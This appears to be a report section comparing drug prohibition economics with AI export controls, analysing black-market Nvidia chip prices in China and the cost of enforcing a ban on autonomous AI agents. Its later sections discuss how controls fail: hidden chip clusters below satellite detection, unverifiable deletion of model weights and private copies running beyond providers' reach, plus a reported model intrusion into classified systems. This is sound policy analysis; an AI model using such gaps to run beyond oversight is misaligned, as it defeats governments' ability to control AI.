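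Preventing one person from starting to use a drug may also keep others from starting, because new users often introduce their friends to it. This effect is largest while use is spreading quickly. Price rises may also reduce use more at that stage, if people who are trying a drug respond to its price more than people who depend on it. Caulkins and Reuter consider the evidence for that difference weak.

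A government cannot know in advance which new drugs will spread, so if nine out of ten would have stayed rare anyway, it has to act against all ten to stop the one that would have spread. This may still save money if acting early against each drug costs less than a tenth as much as fighting an established market.

### Why the evidence is scarce

There is hardly any direct evidence for or against these arguments. Small markets attract little attention and produce few data, so researchers mostly study the drugs that enforcement failed to contain. When a drug stays rare, they can't easily tell whether police stopped it from spreading or few people wanted it. Caulkins and Reuter list PCP, GHB, ketamine and mescaline among the drugs that might have become more common without enforcement, but they accept that these drugs may be less appealing than cocaine or heroin.

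Methamphetamine in Missouri is a more suggestive case. In 1995 the drug was popular on the West Coast but not in Missouri, where it had become widespread by 2010. Caulkins and Reuter doubt that tastes in Missouri changed, and think differences in price and availability are a more likely explanation. Legal consumer goods usually spread very quickly, so enforcement may have delayed the drug's arrival by a decade or more. But the delay might also reflect the time traffickers needed to build connections there, as they would in any illegal trade.

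LSD is one of the few cases in which arrests may have shrunk an established market to a very small one. Its supply in the United States dried up around 2001, after the authorities imprisoned a few important producers. Distribution had already become harder because sellers relied on the crowds at concerts by the Grateful Dead, which ended in 1995, and Phish, which stopped touring in 2000. A market with so few producers and such an unusual way of reaching customers was probably much easier to break than most.

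Examples of a whole country reversing a mass market are rarer still. Caulkins and Reuter suggest that the Chinese government's suppression of opium in the 1950s may be the last one. They also mention a movement in Myanmar that drastically reduced opium production in the territory it controlled between 1998 and 2007. Caulkins and Reuter consider the coercion used in both campaigns incompatible with even modest civil rights, and they know of no similar success by a democratic government.

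## What do the prices of smuggled AI chips show?

American law restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China but not to most other countries, so anyone can compare the black-market price in China with the legal price elsewhere. Miron, by contrast, had to estimate the legal price of cocaine using coffee and anaesthetics as comparisons.

Nobody may send these chips to China, Hong Kong or Macau, or to companies headquartered there, without a licence. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended the licence requirement to five more countries and to any data centre that would give Chinese companies remote access to large amounts of computing power, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

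### Prices from July 2025 to December 2026

Black-market sellers deal mostly in servers, large computers that typically hold eight chips. The B300 and its predecessor, the B200, are among the most powerful chips designed by the American company Nvidia. The table gives the price of an eight-chip server. Some of the dollar amounts and every ratio except the first are calculated from the reported prices.

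| Date | Chip | Price in China | Price in the US | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | 3–3.5 million yuan ($420,000–490,000) | about $300,000 | 1.5 |
| Late 2025 | B300 | 4 million yuan ($570,000) | $400,000–500,000 | 1.1–1.4 |
| April 2026 | B300 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | B300 | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000–550,000 | 2.0–2.8 |
| September 2026 | B300 | over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | $550,000 | 4.1 |
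| 10 October 2026 | B300 | over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | $550,000 | 4.6 |
| Late November 2026 | B300 | about 22 million yuan ($3–3.4 million) | $500,000–1.2 million | 2.5–6.8 |

The B200 price comes from the Financial Times, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. The prices for late 2025 and April 2026 come from a Reuters report in The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. The mid-2026 figure is also from the Financial Times, as cited in Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. The autumn figures are Shenzhen sellers' asking prices, reported in *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志).

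A Washington Post reporter who visited a Shenzhen electronics market heard November quotes of $3 million to $3.4 million for an Nvidia B300 server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. Three resellers gave the South China Morning Post a similar price, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026).

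The reports give different American prices. The Financial Times put the price at nearly $400,000 and Reuters at $550,000, while the South China Morning Post found listings between $770,000 and $1.2 million. The markup in late 2025 could therefore have been anywhere from about 10 to 40 per cent.

The Chinese figures are mostly asking prices, and some offers are probably fake. One broker told Caijing that he had spent two months looking for B300s without completing a sale. A bank loan is better evidence that the chips are worth far more in China. Freedom Bunker cites a Bloomberg report that a Shanghai lender accepted a rack of 72 related Nvidia chips as security for a $14 million loan, or about $194,000 a chip. A B300 costs about $69,000 in the United States, based on a price of $550,000 for an eight-chip server.

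### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips reached China in about three months of 2025. Its reporters used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the deals. At that summer's prices, $1 billion would have bought 16,000 to 19,000 chips if all of it had been spent on B200 servers. One Chinese company accounted for almost $400 million of sales.

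US officials believe smugglers have moved more than 115,000 chips, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. That number matches the capacity of data centres that companies were building in western China, so it may be based more on construction plans than on a count of deliveries.

The research institute Epoch AI made a much higher estimate of between 290,000 and 1.6 million smuggled chips by the end of 2025. Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) reports the range but not the method. At the Financial Times' rate of sales, smugglers would sell only 65,000 to 76,000 chips a year. They would need about four years to reach even the bottom of Epoch's range, and the controls began in 2022. Either the trade was larger at other times or the newspaper's sources saw only part of it.

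The main prosecutions give some idea of its scale.

| Announced | Alleged trade |
|---|---|
| November 2025, US | Hundreds of chips, including at least 50 H200s |
| December 2025, US | At least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s |
| March 2026, US | About $2.5 billion worth of servers made by Supermicro |
| August 2026, Taiwan | 74 servers, worth about $40 million |
| October 2026, US | $300 million worth of chips in servers |

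The H100 and H200 are older Nvidia chips. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* describes the first case. TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips to China* describes the second, in which one man confessed. Most of the other allegations are still unproven.

The Supermicro case, whose defendants include a co-founder of the company, is by far the largest. Engadget puts its size at $2.5 billion, while GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* says prosecutors accuse the defendants of illegally sending $510 million worth of servers to China. The smaller figure may cover only the shipments that investigators traced.

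American authorities are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, over the suspected diversion of chips to China. Nvidia says it had blocked sales to Megaspeed by the summer of 2025. But shipping records show that more than $800 million of equipment containing Nvidia chips reached Megaspeed over the next eight months, according to *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation published in The Business Times.

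### How much of the markup pays for risk?

If smugglers' costs and risks explained the whole gap between Chinese and American prices, as in the risks and prices model, they would have grown many times over within a year. At Reuters' American prices, a B300 server cost about $70,000 more in China than in the United States in late 2025 and about $2.45 million more by late November 2026, which is 35 times as much. With the American prices that make the increase smallest, the gap still grew about elevenfold.

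The prosecutions suggest that the risk of punishment cannot account for most of this gap. The American cases cover about $3 billion of alleged trade. At roughly $37,500 a chip, the American price of a B200, Epoch's range is worth $11 billion to $60 billion, so between 5 and 27 per cent of the trade would have led to charges. This estimate is very rough because it mixes different chips and years.

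Suppose one server in four leads to charges after the smuggler has been paid. To justify a gap of $2.45 million, the punishment would have to be as bad as losing $9.8 million for each server in the case, or $725 million for the 74 servers in Taiwan.

The risk today may be higher than past cases imply. If the authorities seized half of all smuggled servers, a smuggler would have to buy two for each one he delivered, at a total cost of $1.1 million. To bring the price to $3 million, the punishment for each seized server would still have to be as bad for him as losing $1.9 million.

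A risk premium of a few hundred thousand dollars is easier to believe, at least for small operations. Suppose each defendant would want $10 million to serve a prison sentence. The nine people Taiwanese prosecutors charged, apparently over these 74 servers, would together want $90 million, or $1.2 million a server. If the chance of punishment is one in four, the risk premium is about $300,000 a server. The prosecutors allege a profit of about $21 million, according to 世界新聞網's *中國網紅秀Nvidia禁售伺服器 喊價300萬元 比美國貴5倍*, which works out at $284,000 a server. The close match is partly luck, because the $10 million is a guess.

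A large smuggler can spread the same risk over far more servers than a small one. The $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case would buy roughly 5,000 to 8,000 servers at $300,000 to $500,000 each. Even if the three people charged had been certain to go to prison, paying them $10 million each to accept that would have added at most $6,000 per server. Arresting the biggest smugglers could therefore raise the price even if nobody else's risk changed, because small operators have to charge more per server to cover their risk.

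Prices for later delivery also help separate the cost of smuggling from the value of having a server immediately. On 8 September 2026 a seller offered B300 servers in Shenzhen for 10.3 million yuan each, including tax, with delivery in four to eight weeks, according to 财经杂志. Servers already in the city cost over 15 million yuan that month. The American price was about 3.7 million yuan, so the markup was about 6.6 million yuan for later delivery and at least 11.3 million for servers available immediately. If the price for later delivery covered the smuggler's costs and risk, those explain at most 58 per cent of the markup on servers available immediately.

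However, the contract price may have been too low to cover the risk, because sellers could back out. One broker described owners who agreed to sell for 7 million yuan and then saw the market price pass 13 million before delivery. They could pay a 30 per cent penalty, sell to someone else and still be 3 to 4 million yuan better off. A seller who expects to have this option can offer a low price.

### Scarcity, demand and permitted chips

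Cocaine smugglers can order more from growers, but chip smugglers depend on what Nvidia's manufacturers produce and what legal buyers are willing to resell. When few servers reach China, the price can rise to whatever the most eager buyers will pay, and anyone who already has a server to sell keeps the increase. Economists call this extra income a scarcity rent. It does not compensate sellers for danger, although it can look like a risk premium from outside.

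The price of servers with the A100, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Five year old Nvidia A100 servers triple in price in China*. A Chinese company that sells an A100 server it has owned for years faces no new risk at the border, so the increase is a windfall rather than compensation for risk.

Enforcement probably caused much of the scarcity. Reuters' sources said the price of B300s rose sharply after the Supermicro prosecution in March 2026 helped dry up the supply. The prosecution would have frightened other smugglers, and it may also have closed a channel that carried a large share of the trade. The second effect would resemble the closure of methamphetamine's two main ingredient suppliers in 1995.

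A worldwide shortage explains only part of the rise in server prices in China. The hourly price of renting a B300 in the United States rose 70 per cent, from $4.55 in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, according to figures from the start-up Liquid Compute in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). The price of a server in China more than quadrupled over roughly the same period.

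The November 2026 rule is a cleaner test. Chinese companies had legally rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which gave them an alternative to smuggled ones. 方 (2026) reports in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* that after the rule closed most of that route, B300 rents in China rose by almost 10 per cent, while the American rental price fell by 7 per cent to $7.19. Since the two prices moved in opposite directions, the cause was probably the ban rather than a change in worldwide demand. But the rule cannot explain most of the earlier rise in server prices, because sellers were already asking 17 million yuan five weeks before the government announced it.

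Chinese demand for AI chips has also grown. Several Chinese AI developers reported that use of their models in February and March 2026 was up to six or seven times its December level, according to a Morgan Stanley note cited by Reuters. More use requires more chips, and companies will pay more for each chip if it earns them more.

Beijing's policy may have pushed some of this demand onto the black market. From December 2025 to May 2026, the US government approved sales of nearly 900,000 less advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. But in April 2026, Nvidia had still not shipped any of the approved H200s because the two governments disagreed about the conditions of sale. Chinese officials have also urged companies to avoid the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

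The table sets out what would help to tell the explanations apart.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Risk premium | Contract and immediate prices rise together, and smugglers gain little after allowing for punishment | Immediate prices were much higher in September 2026 |
| Scarce smuggled supply | The price falls when new suppliers appear, even if the risk stays the same | Sellers report shortages and a rush of would-be brokers |
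| Worldwide shortage | Prices rise in the US as well | True until October 2026, but not in November |
| Growing Chinese demand | The price rises while smugglers deliver as many chips or more | Use of Chinese models rose, but nobody has reliable monthly deliveries |
| Lack of permitted chips | The black-market price falls when legal chips arrive | The market grew quieter in July 2025, after Nvidia said it would regain licences for the H20 |

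Monthly delivery figures would be especially useful. If the price rises while deliveries fall, supply has probably become riskier or scarcer, whereas if both rise, demand is the more likely cause. Without those figures, no one can calculate exactly how much each explanation contributed, but most of the increase since late 2025 looks more like scarcity than payment for risk.

The rush of newcomers supports this reading. Caijing reports that gold traders, former bitcoin miners and beauty-salon owners have tried to enter the trade. When the broker who spent two months looking for B300s visited a hotel where an owner was supposedly staying, he found 40 or 50 people waiting, all of them brokers. High profits had attracted plenty of people willing to take the risk, but they could not find any servers to sell, so their competition could not bring the price back down.

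### How does the markup compare with cocaine's?

In late 2025 a B300 server in China cost 1.1 to 1.4 times its American price, far below Miron's estimate of two to four times for cocaine. Some earlier chips carried no visible premium. During the Biden administration, Chinese data centres charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*.

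One reason is that the risk of smuggling chips largely ends at the Chinese border. Reselling them inside China is legal if the seller pays the taxes, so shops can display them and companies can sign contracts for them. By contrast, cocaine dealers add most of the drug's final price on the street, where every sale risks arrest.

The Chinese government also long tolerated the imports. Universities and research institutes recorded purchases of restricted chips in public documents, according to GZERO Media. The state earned revenue from the trade, since ordinary imports from Hong Kong carry a 13 per cent value-added tax. Unlike cocaine smugglers, who have to avoid the police in the country where they sell, chip smugglers mainly have to worry about the United States and the countries that help it.

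Detection was weak outside China as well. The Justice Department has brought roughly six smuggling cases. Nvidia, which is better placed than most to know its customers, employed only about three dozen of its 42,000 staff on trade compliance. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied for years that there was any evidence of smuggling, then conceded in December 2026 that he believed it was happening, according to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. The company now plans to require a tracking tool in some foreign data centres, which could raise the risk of detection.

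Violence accounted for about a third of cocaine's cost in 1990, but it is probably a smaller danger for chip traders. Chip traders also cheat one another, but they can sometimes go to the police. When a middleman disappeared with a buyer's money in a related deal for memory chips, a broker reported the fraud to the police in Hong Kong.

The ratio is also low because the legal price of a server is high. A risk premium of $284,000 would multiply the price of a $1,000 product by 285, but it adds only about half to the price of a $550,000 server.

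By late November 2026, the markup on B300s had reached 2.5 to 6.8 times, which overlaps with Miron's range for cocaine and may exceed it. Reselling chips in China was still less dangerous than dealing drugs on the street, so the similar markups probably have different causes. Cocaine's markup has lasted for decades in a market that can replace lost supplies. The markup on chips could fall quickly if smugglers found new suppliers or Washington allowed more sales, as President Trump has suggested it might within two or three years.

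The price rise may not have reduced what Chinese buyers spend on smuggled B300s. The price of a server rose from 4 million yuan to 22 million, so total spending would fall only if buyers bought over 80 per cent fewer. Some buyers can no longer find a B300 at any price and have settled for older chips. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, three of China's largest technology companies, have begun to shift their 2027 budgets towards Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report that 方 cites. Even if smuggling stopped, the Nvidia servers already in China could keep running for years, whereas cocaine users have to keep buying more.

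## What would it cost to enforce a ban on autonomous AI agents?

Controls on chips affect AI agents only indirectly, because an agent is software that can run on chips a company already owns. A ban on agents would have to define what it forbids, and the cost of enforcing it would depend heavily on that definition.

### What could a government ban?

An AI company uses chips to train a model, which means running a huge calculation that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights are saved in a large computer file. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model, and some extra software lets it work as an agent.

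A government could ban any of these steps. The table's figures for training, weights and running come from Barnett (2026), *The Closing Window*, which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

| What the ban forbids | What inspectors would have to find |
|---|---|
| Making advanced AI chips | Factories belonging to a handful of companies |
| Training the most powerful models | Groups of 10,000 to 100,000 chips |
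| Holding model weights | Copies of a file of about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive |
| Running agents | Groups of just a few chips |

Most published proposals would restrict AI training. The closest to a ban on agents may be a 2024 statement, described in Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, that called for banning AI systems that copy themselves, seek power or carry out cyberattacks on their own. Other agents would remain legal.

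The United States has no ban on autonomous AI agents. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight at AI companies, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

### The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues

The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until the dangers are under control. That might take decades.

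The treaty limits how many arithmetic operations a company may use to train a model. It also limits how many chips anyone may keep together without supervision. This second limit is measured in H100s, the older Nvidia chips that appear in several smuggling cases.

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
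| Smaller training runs | Above 10²² operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the maximum. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about two weeks to pass 10²² operations at half their top speed and about four years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden group of chips would therefore be a very slow way to break the main rule.

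To enforce the limits, the coalition would first have to find the world's existing AI chips, using sales records, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. It would track new chips from the factory and move large groups of chips into monitored data centres. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips at first. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of the checking.

The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that neither chip controls nor research limits would be enough on their own. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, so inspectors could interview many of them.

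The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would still allow agents that run on existing models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling access to those models but would have to stop developing better ones. A ban on agents would therefore go further than the treaty. Scher and colleagues say that controlling the running of models would require more invasive measures than controlling their training.

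### What chance of capture would deter one hour of work?

The deterrence formula, p = (w − c − A)/(w + F), gives the chance of capture at which supplying a banned good stops being profitable. For one hour of an agent's work, that chance depends heavily on what the agent can do. The example below is illustrative, and most of its inputs are assumptions.

The running cost, c, can be partly estimated from the rental price of a B300 chip, which was $7.19 an hour in the United States in November 2026. A server with eight of them costs about $58 an hour. If it can run 20 agents at once, each agent costs about $3 an hour. The number 20 is a guess, and the true number depends on the model and the task.

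Suppose the operator also spends $2 an hour on avoidance, the penalty is as bad as losing $100 for each hour the authorities detect, and a worker who could do the same job costs an employer $40 an hour.

An employer who only wants to replace a worker earning $40 an hour will not pay more than $40 for an hour of the agent's work. If enforcement raises the agent's price from $38 to $42, the employer can hire a person instead. Demand for agents to do this kind of work is therefore very elastic near the wage, and enforcement that pushes the price above the wage can eliminate it.

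An agent that works faster than a person is worth more, so an employer might pay up to $400 for an hour in which it does ten hours of human work. Wages don't limit the price of work that no person can do. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* quotes the head of US Cyber Command saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of its classified systems within hours. A government or criminal group might pay far more for that ability than the wages of a few programmers.

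The table gives the chance of capture needed to deter each use. In one column, the authorities stop the agent before the operator can benefit from its work. In the other, they find the agent afterwards and can't take the benefit back.

| What the agent does in an hour | Most a buyer will pay | Chance needed if the work is lost | Chance needed if the work is already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minor task | $10 | 5% | 5% |
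| One hour of a worker's job | $40 | 25% | 35% |
| Ten hours of a worker's job | $400 | 79% | Even certainty is not enough |
| Work no person can do | $1,000 | 90% | Even certainty is not enough |
| Work no person can do | $10,000 | 99% | Even certainty is not enough |

The last column is probably more realistic for agents, because an inspector who finds an illegal agent will usually arrive after it has delivered some of its work. Customs officers who seize a kilogram of cocaine keep it from its buyers. A $100 penalty cannot deter an hour of work worth more than $105. Deterring work worth $1,000 an hour would take a penalty of at least $995 an hour, even if the authorities detected every violation.

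Twenty agents that run all year do about 175,000 hours of work, so a penalty of $100 an hour would total $17.5 million, and a penalty of $995 an hour would total $174 million. A large company could pay the smaller fine, but most small operators could pay neither.

The wage limit would also rise if a ban forced many employers to hire people again, because wages would go up and employers would be willing to pay more for an illegal agent. At a wage of $60, the required chance of capture would rise from 25 to 34 per cent if the work was lost.

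### How do chips and weights compare with drugs?

Chips are in many ways easier to control than drugs. Coca farmers and refiners are numerous and easy to replace, but the most advanced AI chips depend on a few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies make the fast memory they need, and that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. A coalition that controlled these companies could halt production completely, which no government has been able to do with coca.

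Seizing a chip also does more lasting damage to the trade than seizing cocaine. A trafficker can replace the cocaine cheaply, but an operator who loses a B300 server has to pay $550,000 for another at the American price, or several times that on China's black market. The seizure also removes the computing power the server would have supplied, which could have earned about $500,000 a year in rent.

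But the same durability helps operators who escape detection, and even losing a server may not deter operators much. If the authorities seize it after a year, the $550,000 loss works out at about $3 for each hour of agent work it has done. Seizure would raise the cost of an illegal agent, but other penalties would have to provide most of the deterrence.

Model weights are much harder to control than chips or drugs, because anyone with a copy can make another for almost nothing. Seizing one copy doesn't reduce supply as long as another exists, and it barely raises the price, because the replacement cost in the price equation is close to zero.

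| | Cocaine | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can supply more | Many farmers and refiners | A few companies | Anyone with a copy |
| Cost of replacing a seized unit | About 1% of the street price in Colombia | The full price of a chip, if one is for sale | Almost nothing |
| How long a unit lasts | One use | Years | Indefinitely |

A company that buys agents has property, a reputation and employees who might report it, so fines and the threat of prison for its managers should deter it more easily than they deter a street dealer. But the same threats might have little effect on a criminal group and almost none on a foreign government.

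### Why is running a model harder to ban than training one?

Barnett argues that governments should stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. Training the best models takes tens of thousands of chips in large, visible data centres. Running a trained model takes only a few chips, so inspectors would have to find far smaller facilities.

The proposed treaty's limit of 16 H100s makes large training runs impractically slow, but it could still let people run agents without monitoring. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the best models with publicly available weights take up around 1,000 gigabytes. To ban agents, the treaty would need a lower limit, which would bring many more people and companies under inspection.

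Deleting a dangerous model is not enough, because its developer could not prove to other countries that no copy survived. Ordinary training produces many copies because developers spread the weights over many chips and save earlier versions. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. If the weights become public, it may be practically impossible to stop people from using them.

A government can still stop agents that customers reach through a central provider. According to Persuasion, the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and Anthropic had to disable both. Disabling them would not have stopped copies running outside the company's control.

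Inspectors in a monitored data centre would also find it difficult to distinguish illegal agents from legal uses of the same chips. Barnett suggests checking that chips run only approved models, or looking for forbidden kinds of work. If neither method is reliable enough, the coalition could switch the chips off, but that would also end their legal uses.

### What happens as the threshold falls?

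A compute threshold works only while dangerous models need more computing power than the threshold allows. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Today, 16 H100s would need four years to train a model at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. At the estimated rate, after four years of progress the same chips could train an equally capable model in 18 days.

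The rate of progress is uncertain. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and at the highest rate the fall to about 24 days would take only one year. The treaty's research limits are meant to slow this progress, but they may be harder to enforce than the chip controls.

A lower threshold makes enforcement more expensive because more people can break the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from illegal uses, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the first to fail.

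Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts of power, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Smaller ones increasingly look like ordinary commercial buildings. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10-megawatt figure rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

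The table shows how the task grows. The counts come from a 2023 estimate and cover data centres of all kinds. The last column assumes a thorough inspection costs $1 million per site each year, the invented figure used in the earlier example of inspecting 500 sites.

| Smallest facility covered | Power | Data centres worldwide | Detection from outside | Yearly inspection cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
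| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | 335–1,325 | Mostly possible | $0.3–1.3 billion |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | 10,000–30,000 | Mostly impossible | $10–30 billion |

Covering facilities one hundredth the size would thus multiply the cost by 8 to 90, depending on the true counts. The increase might be smaller if small sites were cheaper to inspect, or larger because inspectors would have to find them first. Even the lower limit of 100 H100s is more than six times the treaty's limit, and a ban on running agents would need an even lower one.

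Sales records can help find chips that satellites miss. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If eight chips can run 20 agents, as in the worked example, a million chips could run 2.5 million agents at once. Many of those chips are probably older and slower than B300s, and some of their owners may be willing to declare them.

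Deliberate hiding makes all these figures less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out a hidden facility of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the largest would be hard to hide.

### What if a government breaks the ban?

States usually enforce drug bans, although traffickers sometimes bribe officials. But a government might run banned AI agents itself, for its army or intelligence services. Police cannot arrest a government, so the penalty F in the deterrence formula becomes sanctions or military force.

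Scher and colleagues propose trying diplomacy and economic sanctions first, then disrupting the violator's AI project if those fail. The threat has to be credible, but sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, and attacking a nuclear power could cause a worse disaster than the violation. Barnett accepts that leaders may hesitate to make such threats, but argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably also act against others.

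A government may break the rules because it fears that a rival already is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. They use this to explain why an AI race would be dangerous, and they favour cooperation on safety. But the difficulty of counting AI would also make it harder for either side to trust an agreement.

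*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of this problem in which two countries, one six months behind the other, agree to pause the development of advanced AI. Both benefit from the pause but could gain by cheating. Cooperation is possible only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement.

Monitoring becomes more expensive over time because both countries keep acquiring computing power, which doubles every six months in the model. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years it would need less than six, so its rival would have to detect the cheating sooner. The table shows how long cooperation remains possible.

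| Change to the basic example | Months of cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 0 |

All of these periods are shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, Gan's main example of a proposal. The exact numbers mean little because they rest on assumed values for what each country gains and loses. The more useful result is that a pause needs more monitoring each year if it allows computing power to keep growing. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose could slow that growth by limiting chip production.

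### Are agents already past a tipping point?

Enforcing a ban is cheap while few people use the good, but the use of AI is growing fast. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, up from just over 950. They included more than half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies.

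These are rough signs of how many people use agents, but the market is clearly no longer small. Half-year figures in such filings are often unaudited. The revenue also includes sales to customers who use AI without letting it act on its own, and it can grow because existing customers use more.

The parking example suggests why this growth matters. Suppose a government could punish 1,000 companies a year for using agents, and each punishment cost a company five times what it gained from a year of illegal use. If there were 950 potential offenders, the government could punish them all. If there were 11,900 and all of them broke the law, each would face only an 8 per cent chance of punishment. Illegal use would then be profitable, as it would be with any number of offenders above 5,000.

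But a ban would not turn every legal user into an offender. If Anthropic and its competitors shut down their services, most customers would lose their agents at once. The market would pass the tipping point only if more than 5,000 of those customers then switched to illegal agents. Legal companies might also obey the ban simply because using agents had become a crime.

The illegal market would still have advantages that a new drug lacks. Customers already know what agents can do and have organised their work around them, and public weights and software would be available from the first day of a ban. It is probably too late to keep agents from becoming widely known and used, but that does not show that a ban would be overwhelmed, because nobody has measured how many users would break the law.

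### What would the whole ban cost?

No one appears to have published an estimate of the total cost of enforcing a ban on autonomous AI agents. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat the cost of monitoring as one factor in deciding which chips an agreement should cover. Gan compares that cost with the gains from cooperation, but only in an invented example.

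The inspection figures above range from $0.3 billion to $30 billion a year. For comparison, American governments spent perhaps $40 billion a year on drug control around 2000. But the AI figures leave out intelligence work, chip tracking, courts and the cost of acting against countries that refuse to join. They also depend directly on the assumed cost of $1 million a site.

The value of the lost uses might be much larger than the cost of enforcement. Anthropic's customers paid $16.3 billion for half a year of its services, so the services were presumably worth at least that much to them. A ban would save the resources used to provide the services, but users would lose any value beyond what they paid. The loss would be smaller if the ban covered only agents, leaving customers free to use AI in other ways.

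If monitoring failed and the coalition had to switch off every advanced AI chip, the cost would rise again. At the 2025 price of an H100, about $31,000, the world's 20.2 million chips would be worth around $630 billion. This is only a rough estimate of the idle hardware's value, because chips differ in price and lose value with age.

Such costs could still be worth paying if agents might cause a catastrophe. But a ban that left a few million agents running might not remove much of that danger, so the cheaper kinds of enforcement would be poor value.

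### Is such a ban enforceable?

Scher and colleagues make the strongest case that governments could enforce limits on AI. Training the best models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Only a few companies can make them, and most of the chips are in large data centres, so the coalition could watch those companies and sites without searching every home or office. Few people have the skills to find better training methods. Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now.

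Koopmanschap and Barten support much of this case. They expect inspectors to be able to control declared chips and track new ones, because a coalition can fall back on shutting down data centres or factories. As a precedent for inspections between rivals, Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive checks of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust.

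This case is persuasive for training but much weaker for agents. Scher and colleagues do not claim that their treaty could stop people from running existing models, and they designed it partly to avoid the need to. A ban on agents that run at large providers would probably also be enforceable, since the providers are few and easy to find. Private copies would remain, and their owners may be the least willing to obey.

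Dasdan (2025) makes the strongest general case against enforcement in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. He argues that AI is harder to restrain than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons because the same systems serve civilian and military purposes, compliance is impossible to verify, and newcomers can enter easily. Countries also want AI for both wealth and security, and have no good substitute for it. Each therefore gains by continuing to develop it, even if all would be better off stopping.

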